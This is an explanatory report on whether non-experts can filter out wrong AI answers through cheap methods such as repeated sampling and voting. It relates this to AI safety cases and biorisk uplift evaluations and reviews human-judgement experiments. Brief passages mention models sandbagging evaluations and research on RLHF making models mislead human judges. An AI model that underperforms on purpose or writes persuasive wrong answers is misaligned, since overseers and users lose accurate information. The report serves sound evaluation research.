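# Filtering unreliable AI answers without domain expertise

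## The assumption that novices cannot tell good answers from bad

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions in almost any field, and some of the answers are wrong. Someone who knows the field can often spot the bad ones. A novice, meaning a person without training in that field, whatever their general ability, has to use other methods, such as asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, asking a few different models, having one model criticise another's reply, or looking the claim up. A filter is any procedure of this kind that accepts, rejects or chooses among a model's answers.

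How well novices can filter out bad answers matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax form, and to people who judge whether an AI system is safe to release. One argument in that field is that a model that makes subtle mistakes is of little use to an amateur with dangerous plans, because the amateur will not notice them. This argument is weaker if novices can catch many of the mistakes with little effort.

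### Inability arguments and uplift

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, companies that run hazardous systems often write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice to AI and sorted the arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given the restrictions in place, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause one but reliably won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers at least as credible as human ones. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move through the others in that order as systems grew more powerful.

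To build an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways users or the AI itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not do the real ones. Developers train the system further on examples of those tasks, to bring out any ability it has, and then test it. If it still fails, and nothing is likely to change that while it is in use, they conclude that it is incapable. Clymer and colleagues saw a difficulty in also assuming that the red team is about as inventive as the system's future users. Their example was scaffolding, the software that users build around a model to get more out of it. A short program that asks a model the same question twenty times and counts the votes is very simple scaffolding, so an inability argument has to cover it.

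The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, turned the idea into a template. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. Developers need to test at least the easiest of these, since a system that cannot enable them is unlikely to enable harder ones. Each risk model is tested with a set of security puzzles, with a pass mark for each class of attacker. To set the pass marks, evaluators have to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would score using only internet search.

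Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. In the template, "cannot uplift" means only that the AI cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of the next class of attacker, so merely helping a non-expert work faster does not count as uplift. Other definitions are looser, and the baseline varies. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared people who had Claude and the internet with people who had only the internet. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) used the tools available in 2023 as the baseline, so help that people could already get from other AI models by 2026 also counted as uplift.

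Goemans and colleagues allow for both automated tests and experiments in which people work through the tasks with the AI in a chat window. They want a separate test for attackers who can build an agent around the model, since the agent might do better than the same person chatting. Experiments with people are expensive, and volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. They concede that the shortage of reliable data from such experiments makes an inability case less credible.

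The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a short account for general readers, warns that confidence in such an argument "should decrease" as test results near the threshold at which a system would count as unsafe. The tests may not capture real ability, the threshold may be wrong, and the model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to treat a result near its threshold. In a trial summarised in its February 2026 risk report, people who planned a hypothetical biological attack with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as an internet-only group, below the company's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic applied its stricter protections anyway, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

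### The reasoning, premise by premise

The assumption about novices comes in when the claim concerns a person using the model and not the model alone. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The model is often wrong at the task.
2. A novice cannot tell when it is wrong.
3. So the novice cannot assemble a whole that works.
4. So uplift is small.

A man with no medical training might ask a chatbot to draw up a daily schedule for his mother's six ordinary prescriptions. If the model is wrong about which two she should take hours apart, the schedule will be wrong but look as tidy as a correct one. A pharmacist would notice the error, but the assumption is that the son would not.

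A model's error rate is the easiest of these factors to measure, but the measurements quickly go out of date. Once a model is nearly always right at a task, the argument fails for that task, whether or not novices can spot the remaining errors.

It is harder to say whether a novice can tell good answers from bad, partly because the claim that they cannot has two readings. The weak reading is that a novice cannot judge an answer just by reading it. This is plausible, since wrong answers are as fluent as right ones and the novice has no knowledge to check them against. The strong reading is that no easy procedure would help either. The conclusion depends on the strong reading, which evidence for the weak one does not establish. The son cannot judge the schedule by looking at it, but he can ask three models, see that they disagree about one pair of tablets, and ring the pharmacist about that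 pair. This will fail if all three models make the same mistake, and how often that happens needs to be measured.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on a milder version of the premise. It argues that experts will draw out a model's new abilities before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can "evaluate outputs critically". The essay treats gains among experts as an early sign of gains among novices.

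Whether unnoticed errors make a project fail depends on the kind of task. Some tasks reveal errors quickly. A program with a mistake may crash at once, and the novice can paste the error message back into the chat. A mistake in a medication schedule gives no such signal until somebody feels ill. Unnoticed errors are more likely to cause failure in long tasks, where they accumulate, and in tasks that give feedback late or never.

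In practical work, a person may fail because they lack the skill to carry out correct instructions, which is easy to confuse with poor judgement of answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates "knowledge-based uplift" from real uplift for this reason. People disagree about how much of a barrier this practical skill, or tacit knowledge, is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments which rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic saw no uplift on basic laboratory tasks, but the people without AI also did surprisingly well, which is weak evidence that practical skill was not the obstacle. When novices fail in the laboratory, as many did in a larger trial later run by the research organisation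 Active Site, researchers still have to work out whether the cause was bad answers or a lack of practical skill.

The last step, to small uplift, overlooks that uplift is measured against what a novice could do without AI. That novice is reading web pages, and the internet, as Anthropic pointed out, is full of contradictory and misleading information. If novices are poor judges of AI answers, they are presumably poor judges of web pages too. Uplift is small only if the AI's answers, after whatever filtering the novice manages, are no better than what the same novice would have found with a search engine. In the planning trial with Claude Opus 4, every participant's plan contained critical failures, yet the group with AI scored 63%, against 25% for the group without it. So novices can miss serious errors and still gain a good deal from AI, at least in their written plans. The trial doesn't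 settle whether a better plan that still fails amounts to dangerous help. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, concludes that such evaluations are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs, largely because they reveal so little either way.

### Where developers lean on it

Developers tend to use the premise as one reason among several. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the testing and safety document released with the model. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background produce known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic placed Mythos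 5.1 below the higher threshold, partly because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch".

The remark about mistakes supports a claim about well-funded teams, and it would be unfair to read it as reassurance about amateurs. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, and relies on safeguards there. The remark is also a weaker reason for well-funded teams than it would be for a lone user, because those teams can most easily afford to run every available filter.

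The testing behind the decision can be read as evidence for or against this assumption. Anthropic observed that errors were "more often caught by users who know how to challenge" the model and carried forward by those who did not. When users did challenge it, the model readily revised its plans. Knowing how to challenge a model might require real knowledge of the subject, or it might require little more than the habit of pushing back, which a novice can learn quickly.

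In an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models. The teams with a plant specialist did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Anthropic accepted the organisers' view that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, though specialists were still modestly better at spotting small technical points. The exercise had very few teams, and a microbiologist with a doctorate is a novice only in a loose sense.

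In the same exercise with an earlier model, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). But the system card also contains the strongest version of the assumption that novices cannot tell good answers from bad. Chemistry testers found that the model gave figures with equal confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them, and that the only way to tell was to recalculate them independently. The testers also reported that some estimates changed when they repeated the question, a warning sign that someone with no knowledge of chemistry could notice. It is unclear how many of the invented figures were also unstable, but for any that were, independent calculation was not the only way to detect them.

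Testers of Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model helps most "where the user knows least". One cautioned that this impression might partly come from the difficulty of recognising errors outside one's own field. That caution applies the assumption to the testers themselves, and it is a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much an AI helped them. The company's conclusion was about the model's discernment rather than the user's. It said the model "does not yet distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones" well enough to replace expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, reached a similar view of an OpenAI model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It found that the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

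All this evidence comes from a small number of people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's ruling on that model but objected that it rested on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry, and that no third party had checked it. Also, when an expert catches a mistake, this shows that expertise is sufficient to catch it, but not that it is necessary. Testing whether it is necessary requires giving the same answers to novices, with and without filters, and counting the mistakes they catch.

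Developers have mostly stopped arguing that their most capable models are unable to help amateurs do serious harm. In the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI still judged both models to be below its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. By June 2025, its executives were telling reporters that they expected some successors to reach that threshold, and the company called the danger "novice uplift" (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI then decided to treat a version of GPT-5 as High, according to its *GPT-5* system card. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the same shift at four companies. Clymer and colleagues had predicted roughly this progression.

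Developers still argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous when they assess weaker models or the higher thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic still judged the catastrophic risk from its less protected models to be low because their capabilities were limited. Its summary of the evidence on Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, mentions critical errors that "would prevent real-world success for many actors", but such errors would stop only people who fail to notice them.

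### Putting numbers on a filter

Call the difference between experts and novices in telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones the discernment gap. To measure it, and to see what a filter does to it, three numbers are enough. Let *a* be the base accuracy, the share of the model's answers that are right before any filtering. Let *t* be the rate at which the filter accepts right answers, and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Two results follow:

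- Coverage, the share of all answers that the filter accepts, is *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*.
- Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is *at* divided by coverage.

Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions and gets 40 right, so *a* = 0.4. A novice then applies a filter that accepts 80% of the right answers (*t* = 0.8) and 30% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.3), which is 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Precision is 32 out of 50, or 0.64, compared with 0.4 without the filter. Coverage is 50 out of 100, or 0.50, so the novice has no answer to half the questions.

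| Case | *a* | *t* | *f* | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quiz above | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Filter accepts every right answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Filter accepts half as many wrong answers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Filter cannot tell right from wrong | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Same filter, weaker model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
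| Same filter, stronger model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

For a given model, precision depends only on the ratio of *t* to *f*. Since *t* cannot rise above 1, most of the room for improvement is in lowering *f* by letting fewer wrong answers through. When *t* equals *f*, the filter does not improve precision, however strict it is. The strong reading of the premise is that *t* is close to *f* for every filter a novice can use. The last two rows show that the result also depends on the model's accuracy. A mediocre filter leaves a novice with mostly wrong answers from a poor model and almost entirely right ones from a good model.

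Both rates are averages over a particular set of answers. A filter may reject careless slips easily and let through nearly every error that sounds like something from a textbook, so a low *f* on an easy quiz says little about a hard one. For this reason a fair test gives experts, unaided novices and novices with a filter the same answers to judge. The useful figure is then the share of the discernment gap that the filter removes:

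share removed = (novices with the filter − novices alone) ÷ (experts − novices alone)

Each term is a group's score on the same measure, such as the percentage of answers it sorts correctly into right and wrong. If experts sort 85% correctly, novices alone 60% and novices with a filter 70%, the filter has removed 10 of the 25 points, or 40% of the gap. If the measure is precision, the groups should also accept about the same number of answers, because a group can raise its precision by accepting only the few answers it is surest of. The share can also mislead when experts do badly. If they sort only 65% correctly and novices 60%, a filter that removes the entire gap still leaves novices wrong about a third of the time.

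## How well people judge AI answers unaided

When asked which planet has the most moons, a chatbot might answer Jupiter and explain that it is the largest planet and its strong gravity captures passing objects. The answer is wrong because Saturn has more, but both reasons are true and easy to follow. A reader who knows no astronomy can judge the answer only by how it reads. Experiments on people in this position provide the baseline that any low-effort check has to beat.

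### What a novice has to go on

A novice can notice how fluent and long an answer is, how sure it sounds and whether its parts agree. Fluency is nearly useless for judging accuracy, since a model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Readers tend to trust fluency anyway, because a person who writes easily about a technical subject has usually spent years learning it.

Length and confidence may mislead because of how developers build the models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to supply detail whether or not it helps. They also conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer, which tends to be a firm defence of it. The chemistry testers ran into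 the same problem when they found Claude Mythos 5 equally confident about sourced and invented figures.

Coherence is more useful, but only for detecting errors. If a reply argues for Jupiter and then concludes that the answer is Saturn, a reader who knows no astronomy can still see that something has gone wrong. But a reply that argues for Jupiter throughout may also be wrong.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

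Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge answers using these cues. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, which GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had answered. Others saw trivia that a version of GPT-4o had answered.

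The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own, which is the probability it gives each possible answer. Researchers can read these probabilities, but people using a chat window normally can't see them. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers they rate as 80% likely to be right turn out to be right. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into confidence bands, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of ratings. The calibration gap is how much worse people score than the model on this measure. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people were off by about 29 percentage points, mostly because they trusted the answers too much.

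The choice of questions may explain part of that figure. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to a better success rate would guess too high.

The second measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the judge trusted a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not depend on the success rate, and a score of 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people reading the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. It compares people with the model, whereas the discernment gap compares experts with novices. The people's score is still a useful measure of what a novice can do by reading alone.

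In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement that the model was sure or unsure. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (an AUC of 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57).

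Wording was a better guide when it matched the model's internal confidence. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure", and both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the ratings where wording and confidence matched. But people usually could not correct the answers they doubted. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. A novice who recognises a doubtful answer can raise precision by rejecting it, but still doesn't have the right one.

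Showing people the model's internal confidence would help only to a limited extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews attempts to use such signals to separate right from wrong factual answers and reports AUCs usually between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

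### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the chatbot to score well with that model. If people prefer answers that look right, the chatbot might learn to give answers that look right even when they are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

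The researchers used two small models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. The other model wrote programs. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the first model in two ways, with ratings from a similar reading task and with general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, as a stand-in for the quick tests people tend to write.

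The training hardly improved accuracy, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings from a similar task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Before the training, the first model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, a sign that its answer was unreliable. Afterwards it argued consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

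Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the passage. Under those conditions the model being trained could hardly learn to be right, so it unsurprisingly learned to be persuasive. In one of the three experiments, the critics gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design.

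Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, and they still consider the general danger plausible. Their criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it weakens the human results less. People who had the passage in front of them accepted up to 70% of a model's wrong answers, whatever led the model to write them.

### Conversations, explanations and uncertainty displays

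More recent experiments have studied how people respond to wrong answers, but not how models learn to give them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-option puzzles in science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

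When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted, following the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. When feedback comes late or never, a novice may therefore keep trusting a bad source indefinitely.

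Conversations in the experiment were also much more persuasive than a bare hint stating the answer, which suggests that asking a model to justify its answer is a poor way to test it. The experiment was a harsh test, though. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer, and in Anthropic's tests Claude Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when users challenged it. The puzzles were also tricky enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

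Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied explanations that people read without any conversation. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. One group saw only the answer. The other groups saw the answer with either the model's full working, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

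A third experiment, in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with a model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. A second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could also follow links or search the web, so no group was wholly unaided.

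The results of both experiments can be converted into the two rates that describe a filter. The exam figures below are calculated from the accuracy that Palod and colleagues report for each group and the share of right answers that group accepted.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | *t* ÷ *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems: answer only | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.14 |
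| Exam problems: full working | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Exam problems: summary of working | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| Exam problems: argument for the answer | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Exam problems: arguments for and against | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.44 |
| Medical questions: no uncertainty shown | 0.83 | 0.52 | 1.60 |
| Medical questions: one score per answer | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Medical questions: score for each step | 0.82 | 0.52 | 1.58 |
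| Medical questions: shaded words | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.55 |

People who saw only the answer did little better than chance. If a model gets 40% of its answers right, keeping only the answers these people judged correct would raise precision to about 43%. If people also saw arguments on both sides, precision would rise to about 49%.

People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw the full working or the one-sided argument. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade more than they inform, and that only the two-sided version really helps people tell right from wrong. Their figures are less clear-cut. People who saw the full working gave correct verdicts 60% of the time, the same rate as those who saw both sides, though they accepted more of the wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

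The uncertainty displays did not help people answer the medical questions. Accuracy was 66% with no display and between 62% and 65% with one, a difference too small to be meaningful. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often overall. The scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also made them check less. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

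This seems to conflict with the finding that honest wording about confidence helps. One likely reason is that the displays did not show the answers' reliability accurately enough. The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which often overstate confidence in wrong answers, and did not select answers for which the estimates were good. Misplaced warnings can leave novices worse off than no warnings, because novices rely on them instead of searching the web.

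### Expert judges make mistakes too

Measuring the discernment gap requires showing the same answers to experts and novices, which none of these experiments did. Steyvers and colleagues came closest, by splitting participants according to how well they thought they knew each topic. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable had an AUC of 0.60 and the others 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance. But self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise, and real specialists would presumably do better. It is uncertain how much better, because experts also miss errors.

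In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the changes.

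The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Even when they noticed a problem, they seldom changed their own score.

The expert raters had at least an undergraduate degree and had taught before, but not necessarily in the subject of each video. One biology video placed the copying of DNA too late in the process of cell division. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters, who were novices on this question, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues also excluded planted errors that took outside knowledge to spot, so the 44% reflects teaching judgement and attention more than subject knowledge. A specialist looking for mistakes in their own field might catch far more.

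When a model is strong, its correct answers may be marked wrong because the specialist's own solution contains an error. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with the contributor's own answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. Its score was lower at first, but when the researchers asked the contributors about several answers marked wrong, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions, and the model had been right in each of those cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that answer keys in other tests are also unreliable, and that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations.

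The physics problems also show how narrow expertise can be. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler mistakes. An expert's advantage over a novice therefore depends partly on the model and may shrink as obvious errors disappear.

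Errors in the answer key distort the measured gap most when the model is good. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, but the key is mistaken on five of those 95. The marker then counts ten answers as wrong, though only five are. A perfect judge would accept the five correct ones and appear to have accepted half of the wrong answers (*f* = 0.5). An expert who made the same mistakes as the key would reject all ten and appear flawless. If a weak model gets 40 questions right, the same rate of mistakes in the key affects only two of those answers. The marker counts 62 answers as wrong, and a perfect judge appears to accept just 3% of them.

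When experts score only a little higher than novices, the share of the gap that a filter removes also becomes unstable, even if the key is sound. Suppose experts sort 67% of answers correctly, about what the teaching raters' rates would give with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and unaided novices sort 60%. A filter that lifts the novices to 65% has removed 71% of the gap. With a slightly different panel of experts, the same filter would have removed only 50% of the gap if they had scored 70%, or 125% if they had scored 64%. A figure above 100% can be valid, since it means that novices with a filter did better than experts without one, as the AI judge did on the biology video.

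A trial of low-effort checks therefore needs questions whose correct answers don't depend on one expert's opinion, such as sums a computer can verify or quiz facts that several sources confirm. It should report how well each group did as well as the share of the gap removed. Someone should also recheck the answers where the model and the answer key agree, not just those where they differ, because a mistake in both will otherwise go unnoticed.

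## Asking one model many times and taking the most common answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. A novice who cannot judge an answer by reading it can still check whether other attempts agree with it. In a method called self-consistency, the user asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common final answer. This takes a few minutes and almost no knowledge of the subject. It works well against errors that vary between attempts, but not against errors that the model repeats.

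### How the vote works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question several times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
2. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the working.
3. Count how often each final answer appears.
4. Keep the most frequent one.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning before answering and drew 40 replies to each question. One question was how far Henry rides between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip if he first stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. When PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, chose the most likely word at every step, it did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the right answer,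 25, by different routes. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

The method works because several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of commonsense questions. Most of the improvement came from the first five or ten replies. Newer models make few mistakes on problems this easy, so the size of these gains is mainly of historical interest.

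The vote compares only final answers, so a reply with faulty reasoning can still count towards the right one. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the model correctly ranked two American towns called Albany by size but got both populations slightly wrong. A novice who trusts the winning answer therefore has no particular reason to trust its explanation.

### When a majority is more reliable than a single answer

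The mathematics is much older than language models. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied juries whose members choose between two options, each with the same probability *p* of being right and independently of the others. For an odd number of votes *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* votes are right. With five samples and *p* = 0.6, the chance of exactly three right votes is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. The chance of four is 0.259 and the chance of five is 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time.

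Condorcet showed that if *p*, each juror's chance of being right, is above one half, larger juries are more reliable, and their reliability approaches certainty as they grow. If *p* is below one half, larger juries do worse. This is because adding two votes to a jury can change the outcome only if the majority was a single vote. In those cases, the new votes turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability (1 − p)p² and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when *p* is above one half.

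Adding voters improves the majority's reliability quickly if the voters are reasonably accurate and slowly if they are close to guessing. According to *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001), when 51 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. When 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time.

People who vote in secret may still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and describes a dilemma. Common causes can make votes dependent on each other. Among cases with the same evidence, votes may be independent, but in some of those cases the evidence will mislead most voters, so *p*, the probability that a voter is right, falls below one half.

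When you ask one model the same question many times, each reply is an independent draw, but the same training shapes all of them. If that training included outdated lists of moons, the model may name Jupiter as the planet with the most moons nearly every time. More samples give a better estimate of the model's usual answer, which may be wrong.

The condition on *p* therefore has to hold for each question separately. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a quiz of yes-or-no questions. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, taking the most common of five answers raises its score to 68%. But if it has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, voting raises the first half to 99% and lowers the second to 16%. The overall score falls from 60% to just under 58%.

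With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. List and Goodin proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any other, that option is also the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as voters are added. The first row of the table comes from their calculations, and the second applies the same rule to a case where one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

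| How often the model gives each answer | Right answer wins with 11 samples | With 51 | With 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 35%; wrong answers 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% | 51% | 88% | 97% |
| Right 35%; one wrong answer 45%; the rest scattered | 29% | 19% | 12% |

The model is right 35% of the time in both rows, so only the spread of its errors differs. A novice who sees only the counts cannot tell which row's leading answer is correct, and might even trust the second row more, because its leading answer has 45% of the votes instead of 35%.

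### Choosing an answer and deciding whether to trust it

A person can use repeated answers in two ways. They can take the most common answer to every question, however narrow its lead, which gives 100% coverage. The benefit then depends on how often the most common answer is right. Or they can accept an answer only when most of the replies agree, say eight out of ten, and treat everything else as unknown. This second method is a filter with the two rates introduced earlier, *t* for right answers accepted and *f* for wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also suggested this use, after noticing that PaLM's predecessor LaMDA was more often right on maths problems where more of its replies agreed.

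Disagreement between samples is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a question has one right answer and the most common reply appears in only three of ten samples, a reader who knows nothing about the subject can still conclude that at least seven of the ten are wrong. If all ten replies are identical, they could still all be wrong.

Stopping as soon as a consensus appears can also reduce the number of samples needed. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), this took 60% fewer samples on average than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

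### Comparing answers written in ordinary language

Numbers and option letters are easy to count, but chatbots answer most questions in sentences. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) automated the check for whether two answers mean the same thing. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random choices made during sampling.

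Their method draws ten answers to a question. A language model then compares the answers in pairs, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are over the groups. In its simplest version,

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

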